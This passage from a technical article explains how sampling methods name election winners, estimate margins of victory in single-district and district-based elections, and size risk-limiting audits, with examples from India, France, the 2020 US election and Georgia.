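To name the winner between two candidates, the sampler continues until the sequence excludes one half. If δ = 0.01 and every sampled vote is for A, this takes 11 votes. The ratio at one half is about 93 after ten votes, below the required 100, and 2¹¹/12, or about 171, after 11.

The same sequence can also estimate the margin. Near an even split, each interval extends about equally far on both sides of the sampled share. If a is that distance, the stopping rule e ≥ (1 + 1/ε)a and its proof apply unchanged. The table compares the approaches for a relative margin of 1 percent and δ = 0.05.

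| Task | Margin known | Halving search | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the winner | 15,000 votes | usually 63,000 | about 40,000 |
| Estimate M within 25% | 295,000 votes | 1.1 or 4.4 million | about 1.2 million |

As the margin shrinks, the sample size that PPR intervals require grows faster than the best possible rate, because their width contains the logarithm of the sample size where a double logarithm would be enough. At practical sample sizes, constant factors matter more. *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (Jain, Nair and colleagues, 2022) compares the PPR rule with a method whose theoretical bound has the double logarithm. With two candidates, a 66 percent share for the winner and δ = 0.01, the PPR rule stopped after about 124 votes, while the other method needed 871, or 469 when given the margin in advance.

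*Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) combines two tests by averaging their measures of evidence. One is efficient for a fixed gap, and the other adapts to an unknown small gap. The average of two fair bets is still a fair bet, so the combined test keeps its error guarantee. The average is also at least half of the larger measure, so the combined test loses little compared with the better of the two.

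### Simulated polls of Indian elections

Jain and colleagues extended the PPR rule to any number of candidates. Their version, PPR-1v1, compares candidates in pairs, using only the votes for the two being compared. With K candidates, each comparison has a failure probability of δ/(K − 1). The leader in the sample beats everyone else as soon as it beats the runner-up, so the sampler needs to check only one pair after each vote.

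In simulations with δ = 0.01 and three candidates at 50, 25 and 25 percent, PPR-1v1 identified the winner after 218 votes on average. With five candidates at 35, 33, 12, 10 and 10 percent, where the relative margin is 1 percent, it took 33,660 votes. A method that other researchers published in 2020 took 1,344 and 155,277 votes, respectively. Jain and colleagues also prove that PPR-1v1's average sample size approaches the theoretical minimum as δ goes to zero.

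They then simulated polls of India's 2014 parliamentary election by drawing votes from the official results in its 543 constituencies. The aim was to name the party with the most seats, with at most a 1 percent chance of error. One polling strategy took votes from the constituencies in turn. The other identified the two parties most likely to come first and sampled from the constituencies where a vote would best help separate their seat totals. The table gives the average number of votes drawn over ten runs.

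| Stopping rule | Constituencies in turn | Targeted constituencies |
|---|---|---|
| PPR-1v1 | 471,661 | 256,911 |
| Best version of a 2013 rule | 610,181 | 325,265 |
| Original version of the 2020 rule | 1,767,464 | 951,684 |

With PPR-1v1 and targeted sampling, the poll used an average of 473 votes per constituency and had determined the winner in only 188 constituencies when it stopped. It could stop early because the result was lopsided: the winning party took 282 seats and the next party took 44. The methods ranked similarly in a closer contest in the state of Bihar.

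These polls identify a winner but do not estimate the margin of victory. Even a poll that correctly identified the winner in every constituency would not show how many votes would have to change to alter the national result, because that also depends on how close the race was in each constituency.

### A sequential poll of French voters

Tuynman and Mathieu (2026), in *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems*, designed sequential polls for voting rules based on comparisons between candidates. They measure the evidence against a hypothesis with an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most one if the hypothesis is true. As with the PPR, a large value is unlikely if the hypothesis is true. Their e-values keep this guarantee as data arrive, so a pollster can stop at any time.

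They asked who would have won the 2022 French presidential election under the Borda count. A candidate's Borda score is the number of head-to-head comparisons the candidate wins across all voters and opponents, so a poll can collect comparisons instead of full rankings. The data came from an online experiment with 2,287 voters, reweighted so that their actual votes matched the official result.

In each round, the simulated poll drew one comparison for each of the 66 pairs of the twelve candidates. It then updated a separate test for each candidate of the hypothesis that the candidate was the Borda winner. It eliminated a candidate when the evidence against that hypothesis reached 20, which corresponds to a 5 percent error rate, and stopped comparing a pair once both candidates were eliminated. The poll can name the wrong winner only if it eliminates the true winner, which has at most a 5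 percent chance of happening, so running twelve tests does not multiply the risk of naming the wrong winner.

The last candidate left was Yannick Jadot of the Greens, who had won less than 5 percent of the vote in the real first round. He was also the Borda winner in the full weighted data. The poll used 171 voters and 4,721 comparisons, fewer than half of the 11,286 comparisons it would have needed without dropping pairs. Two other sequential tests took longer in the same simulations.

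Tuynman and Mathieu point out that the polling company Ipsos surveyed 7,321 voters before the election. The comparison favors the sequential poll, because Ipsos was measuring the candidates' support, whereas the sequential test only had to determine who came first and does not estimate Jadot's margin. Even in a two-candidate election, 171 votes would determine the relative margin only to within about 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence.

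## Margins in elections decided by districts

Many countries divide their voters into districts, and the party that wins the most districts takes office. The margin of victory is still the smallest number of changed votes that would produce a different winner. But a changed vote matters only if it helps flip a district, so the margin depends on how each side's votes are distributed among the districts as well as on how many votes each side has.

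### The cheapest districts to flip

Suppose five districts with 100 voters each choose between A and B.

| District | Votes for A | Votes for B | Changed votes that produce a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 48 | 2 |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | 5 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 90 | B already wins |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | B already wins |

A wins by three districts to two, although B has 303 votes to A's 197. B needs one more district, and District 1 takes the fewest changed votes to flip, so M is 2 (or 3 if ties go to A). Extra votes for B in Districts 4 and 5 would not change the winner.

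With two candidates, M is always simple to calculate. If A wins *a* districts and B wins *b*, B draws level by flipping (a − b)/2 of A's districts, rounded up. Flipping a district requires changing half as many votes as A's lead there. M is the sum of these changes over the number of districts B needs, starting with those where A's lead is smallest.

The relative margin cannot be much more than 25 percent. Even if A wins every district unanimously, B needs only half of the votes in half of the districts to win. In a single-district election, the limit is 50 percent.

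With three or more candidates, a rival can catch up in several ways. De and colleagues point out that the gap between the winner and the rival closes by two districts when a district passes from the winner to the rival, and by one when a district passes from the winner to a third candidate or from a third candidate to the rival. Suppose the winner has ten districts and the rival eight. The rival might need 3,000 changed votes to take one of the winner's districts and tie at nine each. If a third candidate is only 500 changed votes short in each of two of the winner's districts, changing 1,000 votes flips both and leaves the winner and the rival tied at eight. Listing districts by lead is no longer enough, but a computer can still use the full results to quickly find the combination that needs the fewest changed votes.

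### The 2020 American presidential election

American presidential elections work in a similar way, with states as the districts. In 2020, Joe Biden won 306 electoral votes to Donald Trump's 232. The Council on Foreign Relations' *2020 election numbers* puts the popular vote at 81,283,098 to 74,222,958, a lead of about 7 million. If the national total had decided the election, the margin of victory would have been about 3.5 million votes.

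In 2020, Trump needed 37 more electoral votes to tie at 269. The three states that Biden won most narrowly, Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, had 11, 16 and 10 electoral votes, for a total of 37, according to the National Archives' *2020 Electoral College Results*. Pew Research Center's *It's not just 2020* gives Biden's leads in those states as about a third, a quarter and six-tenths of a percentage point, respectively.

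Together, the three leads came to about 43,000 votes, though an NPR report carried by WUOT (2020) in early December put the total at 44,000. Changing about 21,500 votes in the right places would therefore have produced a tie. That is 0.013 percent of the roughly 160 million votes cast, and less than a hundredth of the margin a national count would have given.

In a tie, the House of Representatives chooses the president, with one vote for each state's delegation. For a majority, Trump would have needed one more electoral vote. He could have gained it with the fewest changed votes in Nebraska's second congressional district, which Biden won by about 22,000 votes. That would have raised the total to about 32,500 changed votes.

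Every district counts equally in the model that Dey, De and their colleagues study, but in the presidential election states have different numbers of electoral votes, so the smallest leads are not always the best ones to overturn. If Trump had been 12 electoral votes short of a tie, flipping Georgia alone would have been enough. Biden's lead was slightly smaller in Arizona, but flipping Arizona would have left Trump one electoral vote short. Maine and Nebraska give two electoral votes to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district, so a single changed vote there can affect two contests at once.

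### Estimating the margin from a sample of districts

In 2022, Dey and colleagues gave a method for estimating the margin to within εn votes when there are two candidates. It assumes that no district has more than κ times the average population, where κ is a constant of at least 2. It has three steps:

1. Draw ℓ₁ = (27κ²/ε⁴) ln(16/δ) districts at random with replacement.
2. In each of them, draw ℓ₂ = (27κ²/ε²) ln(8ℓ₁/δ) votes with replacement and estimate how many votes A and B received there.
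3. Compute the margin of victory as if the sampled districts were the whole election, and multiply it by k/ℓ₁, where k is the real number of districts.

For small enough ε, the result satisfies the additive guarantee. The total sample size is ℓ₁ℓ₂, which grows as 1/ε⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A factor of 1/ε² comes from the number of votes sampled in each district, because A's share there must be estimated to within about ε/(3κ). The other 1/ε⁴ comes from the number of districts sampled. The proof divides the districts into those B would have to flip, the rest of A's districts, and B's districts, and it requires the sample to reproduce each group's share of all districts to within ε²/(3κ). When the margin is about εn, the districts to flip may make up only about ε/κ of the total. The proof counts this group with a relative error of about ε, and multiplying that error by the group's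 share gives the ε² in the required accuracy.

For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and κ = 2, the method requires about 5.5 million district draws and 215,000 votes per draw, or 1.2 trillion votes in all. No country has close to 5.5 million districts, so the same districts would be drawn repeatedly. In India's parliamentary elections, each of the 543 constituencies would be drawn about 10,000 times on average.

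Most of this cost comes from the proof and is avoidable. Suppose the sample misjudges the share of districts that B must flip by θ. It then miscounts θk districts, and flipping one costs at most κn/(2k) votes, so the estimated margin is off by at most θκn/2. Setting θ = ε/κ limits this error to half of the tolerance and leaves the other half for errors in the district results. Applying the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to A's margins in the different districts then gives

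ℓ₁ = κ² ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) and ℓ₂ = κ² ln(4ℓ₁/δ)/(2ε²).

The total now grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε⁶. In the same example, the sampler needs 2,059 votes from each of 738 districts, or about 1.5 million votes.

Both calculations ignore rounding to whole districts, which is harmless when there are hundreds of districts but not when there are only a few. Suppose A wins two of three equal districts unanimously and B wins the third. B has to flip a whole district by changing half its votes, so M = n/6. In a large sample drawn from these districts, B would catch up after flipping a sixth of the draws, so the estimate would be close to n/12.

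For a multiplicative guarantee, Dey and colleagues repeat their additive method with ever smaller tolerances until the estimate is large by comparison. The expected number of votes is at most of the order of

(1/(ε⁷γ⁶)) · ((1/ε) ln(1/(εγ)) + ln(1/δ))²,

again for two candidates and districts of at most κ times the average population. The tolerance has to fall to about εγ, which turns 1/ε⁶ into 1/(ε⁶γ⁶), and the many rounds of nearly full size add another factor of 1/ε. According to this bound, a relative margin one-tenth as large takes about a million times as many votes, compared with a hundred times as many in a single district.

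### Polling every district

With only a few hundred districts, it is simpler to poll all of them. Dey and colleagues do not consider this option, but Hoeffding's inequality gives its cost directly. Estimating A's share in one district to within ε, with failure probability δ/k, takes ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²) votes. The total for k districts is therefore

ℓ = k · ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²),

and with probability at least 1 − δ every district's estimate is within ε of the truth. The sampler then scales each estimate to the known number of votes in that district and computes the margin of the resulting imaginary election.

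This margin is within εn of the true one, by the same argument as for the imaginary electorate with ranked ballots. In a district with n′ votes, changing at most εn′ of them turns the real result into the estimated one, so at most εn changes across all districts turn the real election into the imaginary one.

This argument does not depend on the districts' sizes or require them to have equal weight, so it also applies to electoral votes if each voter belongs to only one district.

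For India's 543 constituencies, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 465 votes per constituency, or about 250,000 in total. Sampling districts by the improved calculation above, with κ = 2, requires fewer votes only when there are more than about 2,800 districts.

If all districts have the same number of voters, the sample can be even smaller. B never has to flip more than about half of the districts, so errors in the district shares can shift the margin by only about half as much. An accuracy of 2ε in each district is therefore enough, which reduces the sample to 117 votes per constituency, or about 64,000 in total.

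A tolerance of 0.1 is very loose, however, because the relative margin cannot be much more than 0.25. With ε = 0.01, the general formula requires about 46,000 votes per constituency, or 25 million in total. Even this tolerance would have been too loose to measure the margin in 2020, since 1 percent of the votes cast was about 1.6 million, about 75 times the number of changed votes needed for a tie.

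The estimate can also be far too low when many districts are close. Suppose A wins all of 101 equal districts by 52 percent to 48. B needs 51 of them, so the relative margin is about 1 percent. With 465 sampled votes per district, the estimate averages about 0.3 percent. By chance, B appears to have won some districts, and the calculation takes the rest of the 51 from the districts where A's lead in the sample is smallest. Under plurality in a single district, by contrast, sampling error makes a close race look less close.

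When a poll covers every district, much of its sample comes from safe ones. In the 2020 US presidential election, the margin depended on the leads in three states, so a more precise figure for California would not have improved the estimate. A pollster could take a small sample everywhere to identify the safe districts and then concentrate on the close ones, as Jain and colleagues did with targeted polls to identify the winner in India. Sampling more votes in the close districts would reduce random error there, but not a polling bias that those districts share.

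### Naming the winner with fewer votes

Dey and colleagues mainly study how to name the winner. They first show that if M is at least εn, the winner takes at least εk/3 more districts than anyone else. If the lead were smaller, a rival could catch up by taking over a few of the least populated districts, which together have fewer than εn voters.

A sampler can draw about 1/ε² districts and about 1/ε² votes in each, then name the candidate who leads in the most sampled districts. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ votes in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Mistakes in very close districts do little harm because changing a few votes there would make the mistaken results correct without changing the overall winner.

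This method works for any number of candidates, and the sample size doesn't depend on the number of districts. It also extends to other voting rules within the districts, where it needs about 1/ε² times as many votes as sampling one district under the same rule. But its constants are large, so for ε = δ = 0.1 it needs about 126,000 district draws and 124,000 votes per draw.

The method requires a known minimum margin. For two candidates, Dey and colleagues also give versions that work without one. With εn now denoting the true margin, these versions still need about 1/ε⁴ votes if no district is much larger than average, and about 1/ε⁶ if district sizes are arbitrary.

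They also prove that if the sampler fixes the number of districts and the number of votes per district in advance, neither number can be much smaller than 1/ε². But the elections that require many districts are different from those that require many votes per district, and De and colleagues used this in October 2026 to reduce the total number of sampled votes to about 1/ε².

The table shows three elections with equal districts and a relative margin of 1 percent. B wins any remaining districts. The last three columns leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

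| Share of districts A wins | A's share of the vote in each | Districts to sample | Votes per district | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 100% | 2,500 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 60% | 60% | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 52% | 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

In the top row, the sampler can tell who won a district from a few votes, but needs many districts to see that A won more than half. In the bottom row, A wins every district, so a few districts are enough, but the sampler needs many votes from each because the races are close. A sampler who knows which row applies needs only about 10,000 votes, while one who prepares for both difficulties at once draws 2,500 votes in each of 2,500 districts, or 6.25 million.

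De and colleagues prove that every two-candidate election with a margin of at least εn has a similar trade-off if ε is at least 4/k. For some α between ε/8 and 1/2, the winner wins at least (1/2 + α)k districts by at least about εn/(αk) votes each, up to a logarithmic factor. In districts of average size, this is a relative margin of about ε/α. The sampler needs about 1/α² districts and α²/ε² votes in each, for a total of about 1/ε² votes regardless of α.

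The proof lists the districts that B would have to flip, from the largest margin to the smallest, and treats the first few separately. If no suitable α existed, the margin in the i-th district would have to be below a small constant times εn/(i · ln(1/ε)). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only logarithmically, so these margins would add up to less than εn, which contradicts the election's margin of at least εn.

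The algorithm does not know α, but it can try about log(1/ε) guesses, starting at 1/2 and halving until the guess is about as small as ε. With a wrong guess, it may sample too few districts or too few votes in each, but it is unlikely to name the wrong winner. It counts a district for a candidate only if the lead there is larger than sampling error could easily explain, and it names a winner only if the lead in districts is also clear. Otherwise it moves on to the next guess.

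The algorithm finds a suitable ε in the same way, so it does not need a minimum margin as input. If its guess for ε falls to 1/√n, it reads every vote.

Districts of unequal size no longer add much to the number of votes that must be sampled. De and colleagues ignore districts with far more than 1/ε times the average population, because there are too few of them to affect the result. They sort the rest into classes by size, so that the largest district in a class has at most about twice the population of the smallest. In a class where districts have about r times the average population, a given margin in votes is a smaller share of the district, so each sampled district needs r² times as many votes. But there can be at most about k/r such districts, so the sampler can tolerate a larger relative error in counting them and needs to visit only 1/r² as many, which keeps the total number of votes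 sampled from the class about the same whatever the value of r.

### More than two candidates

De and colleagues describe extending the algorithm to many candidates as the hardest part of their work. With two candidates, the algorithm looks for one who wins more than half of the districts. With more candidates, the overall winner may win far fewer than half, so the algorithm has to compare each candidate with every rival.

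To show that W beats C, the method compares two counts. The first is the number of districts that W wins safely, meaning that no other candidate could win them if a small number of votes changed. The second is the number of districts that C wins or could win if a small number of votes changed. W won at least as many districts as the first count, and C won at most as many as the second, so W must have won more districts than C if the first count is larger.

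De and colleagues prove that when W is the true winner, each rival has a suitable α that makes the difference between the two counts about αk. This α may differ between rivals, but the algorithm can try the same list of guesses for all of them.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm names the right winner after reading a number of votes of the order of

(1/ε²) · ln(m/δ) · ln(1/δ),

apart from further logarithmic factors. The number of candidates m appears because the estimates have to be accurate for all candidates at once. De and colleagues leave open whether this dependence on m is necessary. The factor 1/ε² is unavoidable, because an ordinary plurality election is a district election with one district.

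This result is only of theoretical interest for a real parliament, because the algorithm's accuracy settings multiply 1/ε² by tens of billions, even before the logarithmic factors.

The algorithm also finds the winner without estimating the margin. It can stop once the evidence for one candidate is clear, which in a landslide may happen long before the sample shows how many votes would overturn the result. De and colleagues list estimating the margin of a district election as an open problem. Any method needs at least about 1/ε² votes for an additive guarantee, but the improved calculation for sampled districts above takes about 1/ε⁴.

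## How the margin sets the size of a risk-limiting audit

An election auditor, unlike a pollster, starts with a reported count of all the votes. The number of ballots the auditor has to read depends mainly on the size of the reported lead and on whether the auditor can compare each ballot with the machine's record of it.

Auditors usually use the diluted margin μ, the reported lead as a share of all ballots. With two candidates and no invalid votes, μ = 2γ.

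### From the paper trail to the stopping rule

A risk-limiting audit needs paper records that voters had a chance to check. Lindeman and Stark prefer ballots that voters mark by hand, because voters may not look at a record that a machine prints for them. Officials also have to show that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots since election day. Lindeman and Stark warn that without that evidence the audit "might be mere theater", because a careful reading of tampered paper can confirm the wrong winner.

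The auditors then need a ballot manifest, which lists the batches of stored ballots and the number of ballots in each. Suppose three batches hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots. The auditors number the ballots from 1 to 822, and if they draw the number 254, they take the 24th ballot in the second batch. To prevent anyone from rigging the draw, officials and observers can roll dice to produce a starting number, or "seed", for a published random number generator. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the list of selected ballots.

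The auditors read the selected ballots by hand and update a measure of the evidence. They stop when it reaches a threshold that depends on the risk limit α. They may also switch to a full hand count at any point, whose result replaces the reported one.

The risk limit holds whatever made the reported outcome wrong, whether a software bug, a badly configured scanner or fraud. Lindeman and Stark note that people sometimes mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final outcome is wrong. That chance is normally much smaller, because most reported outcomes are right. If one reported outcome in 100 were wrong and the risk limit were 5 percent, audits would leave the wrong winner in place in at most one contest in 2,000.

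### Ballot polling

A ballot-polling audit uses only the votes on the sampled ballots. The best-known method is BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) based on Abraham Wald's test for a known margin.

Suppose that every ballot has a vote for A or B, and that A is the reported winner with a lead of μ. A's reported share is then (1 + μ)/2. BRAVO compares how probable the sampled votes are if this share is right with how probable they are in a tie. A vote for A is 1 + μ times as probable under the reported share as in a tie, and a vote for B is 1 − μ times as probable. The auditor therefore starts with T = 1 and multiplies it by 1 + μ for each vote for A and by 1 − μ for each vote for B. After a votes for A and b votes for B,

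T = (1 + μ)^a (1 − μ)^b.

The audit stops when T reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a risk limit of 5 percent. With a reported lead of 10 percent, 100 ballots that split 55 to 45 bring T to only 1.65. If the ballots keep splitting in that proportion, T passes 20 after about 600 ballots in total.

The risk limit follows from Ville's theorem, as the guarantee for confidence sequences did. In a tie, the two factors are equally likely and average exactly one, so by the theorem T has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. If A actually lost, the average factor is below one and the chance is smaller. For example, if the reported lead is 10 percent but A lost by 10 percent, T reaches 20 with probability at most 1 in 8,000.

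If the reported share is right, the logarithm of T grows on average by

((1 + μ)/2) ln(1 + μ) + ((1 − μ)/2) ln(1 − μ)

per ballot, which is about μ²/2 when μ is small. It has to grow to ln(1/α), so the expected sample size is about

2 ln(1/α)/μ².

Because μ = 2γ, this equals ln(1/α)/(2γ²), the same number that Hoeffding's inequality gives for naming the winner when the margin is known. But BRAVO's figure is an average, and the audit can stop much earlier or later. At a 5 percent risk limit, about one audit in ten finishes with less than a third of the average number of ballots, and one in ten needs about twice the average or more. Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020) attributes this variation to "the luck of the draw". According to the notes for *rlacalc*, an online calculator for audits, the sample size can vary by a factor of ten or more.

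With more than two candidates, the auditors run a separate test for each reported loser, using only the ballots for that candidate or the reported winner, and stop when every test has passed. They do not have to divide the risk limit, α, among the tests. If the reported winner did not win, at least one test compares them with a candidate who got at least as many votes. That test passes with probability at most α, so the probability that every test passes is also at most α.

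An audit of a large contest with a comfortable lead needs only a tiny sample. Lindeman and colleagues calculated the expected sample size for 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008 and found a median of 307 ballots. In California in 2008, where Barack Obama received 61.1 percent of 13.7 million votes, Lindeman and Stark estimate that about 97 ballots would have been enough at a 10 percent risk limit. About 24 of them would have come from Los Angeles County, and perhaps one from the 14 smallest counties combined.

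That estimate uses a slightly more cautious version of the test, which subtracts one percentage point from the winner's reported share. This makes a needless hand count less likely if the reported share is a little too high, but it requires more ballots in a close contest. For a reported share of 52 percent and a 10 percent risk limit, it raises the expected sample from about 2,900 ballots to 3,860.

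### Comparing ballots with machine records

Some voting systems keep a cast vote record for each ballot, which shows how the system read it. In a comparison audit, auditors first check that these records add up to the reported totals. They then draw ballots at random and compare each one with its record.

Let e be the number of votes by which the record of a ballot overstates A's lead. If the machine recorded a vote for A but the paper shows a vote for B, then e = 2. If the paper shows no valid vote, e = 1. An error that hurts A makes e negative. If A did not win, the errors across all ballots must add up to at least the reported lead, so e averages at least μ per ballot. No ballot can contribute more than two, so at least a fraction μ/2 of the records must be wrong.

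The chance of drawing ℓ ballots without finding any of these errors is therefore at most (1 − μ/2)^ℓ. Setting this equal to α gives a sample size of about

2 ln(1/α)/μ,

or 6.0/μ at a 5 percent risk limit.

Real audits also have to deal with the occasional error. The standard method comes from Stark (2010), in *Super-Simple Simultaneous Single-Ballot Risk-Limiting Audits*, and a set of course notes, *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, derives it step by step. It again uses a running product, in which each ballot contributes the factor

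(1 − e/(2g)) / (1 − μ/(2g)),

where g is a constant slightly above 1. If A did not win, e averages at least μ, so the average factor is at most one and Ville's theorem applies as before. A ballot that matches its record has e = 0 and raises the product slightly.

The constant g limits the effect of two-vote overstatements. With g = 1, a single two-vote overstatement would multiply the product by zero, and only a full hand count could end the audit, even if the auditor had merely pulled the wrong ballot from the box. With Stark's value of 1.03905, a two-vote overstatement divides the evidence by about 27, and a one-vote overstatement roughly halves it. This value also raises the sample needed when there are no errors by 4 percent, to about 6.2/μ.

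Lindeman and Stark turn the method into a rule that needs only pencil and paper. At a 10 percent risk limit, the audit can stop after 4.8/μ ballots if it has found no errors. Each one-vote overstatement adds 1.4/μ ballots, and each two-vote overstatement adds 7/μ. For a lead of 1 percent, these numbers are 480, 140 and 700 ballots. Understatements reduce the required sample, but by less than overstatements of the same size increase it. (The figure 6.2/μ also appears in their article, but there it is the sample size for a 10 percent risk limit with one one-vote overstatement.)

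They describe an audit of this kind in Merced County, California, in November 2011. The leading candidate for mayor of the city of Merced led by 194 votes. The county's voting system could not report how it had read individual ballots, so officials scanned all 7,120 ballots and a doctoral student, Kai Wang, wrote software to interpret the images. The software found the same winner, with a lead of 192 votes, or 2.7 percent of the ballots. Auditors then compared 198 random ballots with the software's interpretations and found no differences, which confirmed the winner at a 10 percent risk limit. Ballot polling would have taken about 3,800 draws on average, more than half the number of ballots in the contest.

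### Why the cost is squared in one case and linear in the other

The table gives the sample sizes for a 5 percent risk limit when the reported result is right. It assumes two candidates, no invalid votes and sampling with replacement.

| Reported lead | Result with a million ballots | Ballot polling, on average | Comparison, if no errors turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 550,000–450,000 | 600 | 61 |
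| 1% | 505,000–495,000 | 60,000 | 622 |
| 0.1% | 500,500–499,500 | 6 million | 6,224 |

If the lead is one-tenth as large, a polling audit needs a hundred times as many ballots, but a comparison audit needs only ten times as many. In the last row, ballot polling would require more draws than there are ballots, so a full hand count is the sensible choice. A comparison audit of the same contest would require reading fewer than 1 percent of the ballots.

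In a polling audit, the sampled ballots give conflicting evidence even when the reported result is correct. If A leads by 1 percent, 1,000 random ballots will on average contain ten more votes for A than for B, but the difference typically varies by about 32 votes from one sample to the next. As a share of the sample, this variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so confirming a margin of μ takes a number of ballots proportional to 1/μ². The two-coin bound shows that no test using only the sampled votes can succeed with far fewer ballots.

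A comparison audit avoids the variation by looking only at differences between the paper ballots and the machine's records. Whether a sampled ballot is for A or B doesn't matter if the machine read it correctly. If all the records are right, every sampled ballot adds evidence that the outcome is right. If the outcome is wrong, at least one in every 2/μ records must be wrong, so a sample of a few times 2/μ ballots will very probably include an error. With a lead of 1 percent, each matching ballot strengthens the evidence by about 0.5 percent, compared with an average of only about 0.005 percent per ballot in a polling audit.

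The sample size of a comparison audit is roughly inversely proportional to the lead only when the records are accurate. If 0.1 percent of the records overstate the lead by one vote and another 0.1 percent understate it by one vote, the expected sample rises from about 123 ballots to about 125 for a lead of 5 percent, and from 6,224 to about 13,700 for a lead of 0.1 percent. Without the understatements, the net error would be as large as the 0.1 percent lead, and the audit would have to go to a full hand count. The workload is therefore predictable from the reported margin only when errors are rare compared with the lead, although Verified Voting describes it as completely predictable.

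### Does an audit need a sampled estimate of the margin?

Dey and Narahari argue that auditors, like pollsters, need a good estimate of the margin from a small number of votes, because the sample size for an audit also depends on the margin.

The argument works for pollsters, who have no count to start from, but an auditor already has the reported margin. The risk limit holds even if that margin is wrong. In BRAVO, the reported lead determines only the sizes of the bets. If it is too high, the auditor may read more ballots than necessary, but a wrong outcome still has at most an α chance of passing the audit.

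Estimating the margin first would also require a far larger sample than the audit itself. A ballot-polling audit needs about as many votes as determining the winner when the margin is known, and estimating M to within a factor of 1 ± ε needs roughly 1/ε² times as many. If α and δ are both 5 percent, the ratio is about 31 for ε = 0.2 and about five for ε = 0.5. For a lead of 1 percent, the estimate with ε = 0.2 needs 1.8 million draws, while a comparison audit that finds no errors needs 622 ballots.

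The estimate would also make the audit redundant. To estimate the margin to within 20 percent, the sampler must estimate A's share of the votes to within a fifth of its distance from one half, and a sample that precise already shows who won.

A sampled estimate is more useful when there is no reported margin or good reason to doubt the reported one. Under a ranked voting rule, for instance, officials may publish the winner and the scores but not the number of ballots that would have to change to alter the outcome. Or observers may suspect that the reported winner won by much less than the official figures show. That would not invalidate an audit, but it could make the planned sample far too small. Even then, a separate estimate is often unnecessary, because some tests estimate the margin as ballots are sampled and use the same ballots to check the winner.

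### Planning the sample

The risk limit holds for any margin, but before officials can certify the result, they have to decide how many staff to hire and how many ballots to retrieve. To do that, they need to know the margin to within a small percentage of its value.

If the true lead is 1 percent and the risk limit is 5 percent, a ballot-polling audit needs 60,000 ballots on average. A planner who assumes a lead of 2 percent will prepare for 15,000 ballots, and one who assumes 0.5 percent will prepare for 240,000. Halving the assumed margin quadruples the planned sample, whatever the margin.

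An additive guarantee doesn't protect against such mistakes. If the true lead is 1 percent and the planner's estimate may be off by one percentage point, the estimate could be anything from 0 to 2 percent, and the planned sample anything from 15,000 ballots to a full hand count. A multiplicative error of at most 20 percent would keep the planned sample between 0.7 and 1.6 times the right size. Dey and Narahari's example, a relative margin estimated to within 0.1, allows an error of 20 percentage points in the lead, which is too imprecise for planning the audit of almost any contested election.

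In a comparison audit, the planned sample size is inversely proportional to the assumed margin, so halving the margin only doubles the sample. In ballot-polling audits and opinion polls, the sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. Dey and Narahari write that the sample size is "inversely proportional" to the relative margin in all the applications they discuss, including audits and polls, which is wrong for ballot polling and opinion polls. They cite Canetti and colleagues for the remark, but the lower bound in that work also contains the square of the margin.

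### Georgia in 2020

Georgia's 2020 presidential election is the best-known case in which a small lead made sampling impractical. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about 0.25 percentage points, with about five million votes cast. State law required an audit of one statewide contest, and Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, chose the presidential race.

At a 5 percent risk limit, a ballot-polling audit of such a result takes about 960,000 draws on average, with a one in ten chance of taking around twice as many. Staff would have had to find each of these ballots individually in boxes all over the state. Taking out a stack of ballots and counting them all is quicker, so Georgia had its counties count every ballot by hand.

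The counties finished in about a week. The hand count confirmed that Biden had won, by about 12,300 votes, and found several thousand ballots that a few counties had left out of their original totals. A full hand count meets any risk limit, provided that the paper is trustworthy and people count it accurately. Most in-person voters in Georgia had used touchscreen machines that print the ballot, and Lindeman and Stark consider that kind of paper record weaker than a hand-marked one.

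If Georgia had been able to match individual ballots with machine records, about 2,500 ballots would have been enough at the same risk limit, assuming no errors in the sample.

### Statewide audits since then

Risk-limiting audits have become much more common. No state required them in 2012, according to Lindeman and Stark. Texas officials say 16 states now use them, Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*. All 50 states and Washington, D.C. now carry out some kind of post-election audit, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*.

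Georgia still uses very large samples. It hand-counted 753,651 ballots to audit its 2024 presidential result, which had a lead of 2.2 percent, according to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*. For that lead and a 5 percent risk limit, a ballot-polling audit would need about 12,400 ballots on average, and an audit comparing individual ballots would need fewer than 300 if it found no errors.

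The difference arises because Georgia compares whole batches. Auditors draw batches at random, count every ballot in them by hand, and compare the totals with the machine's totals for the same batches. The number of batches grows only in proportion to 1/μ, but each one may contain hundreds or thousands of ballots. Most of that counting adds little information, since, as Lindeman and Stark point out, 100 random ballots can give an auditor almost as much information as 100 whole precincts. The method's practical advantages are that it does not require a record for each ballot and that nobody has to search a box for a particular ballot.

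Stark (2023) proposes a method called ONEAudit, which uses batch totals to give every ballot in a batch an artificial record based on the batch's average vote. Auditors can then compare single ballots instead of counting the whole batch. In Georgia's 2022 audit, officials tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, although the expected number was about 103,000. Stark calculates that ONEAudit would have needed about 1,300 cards.

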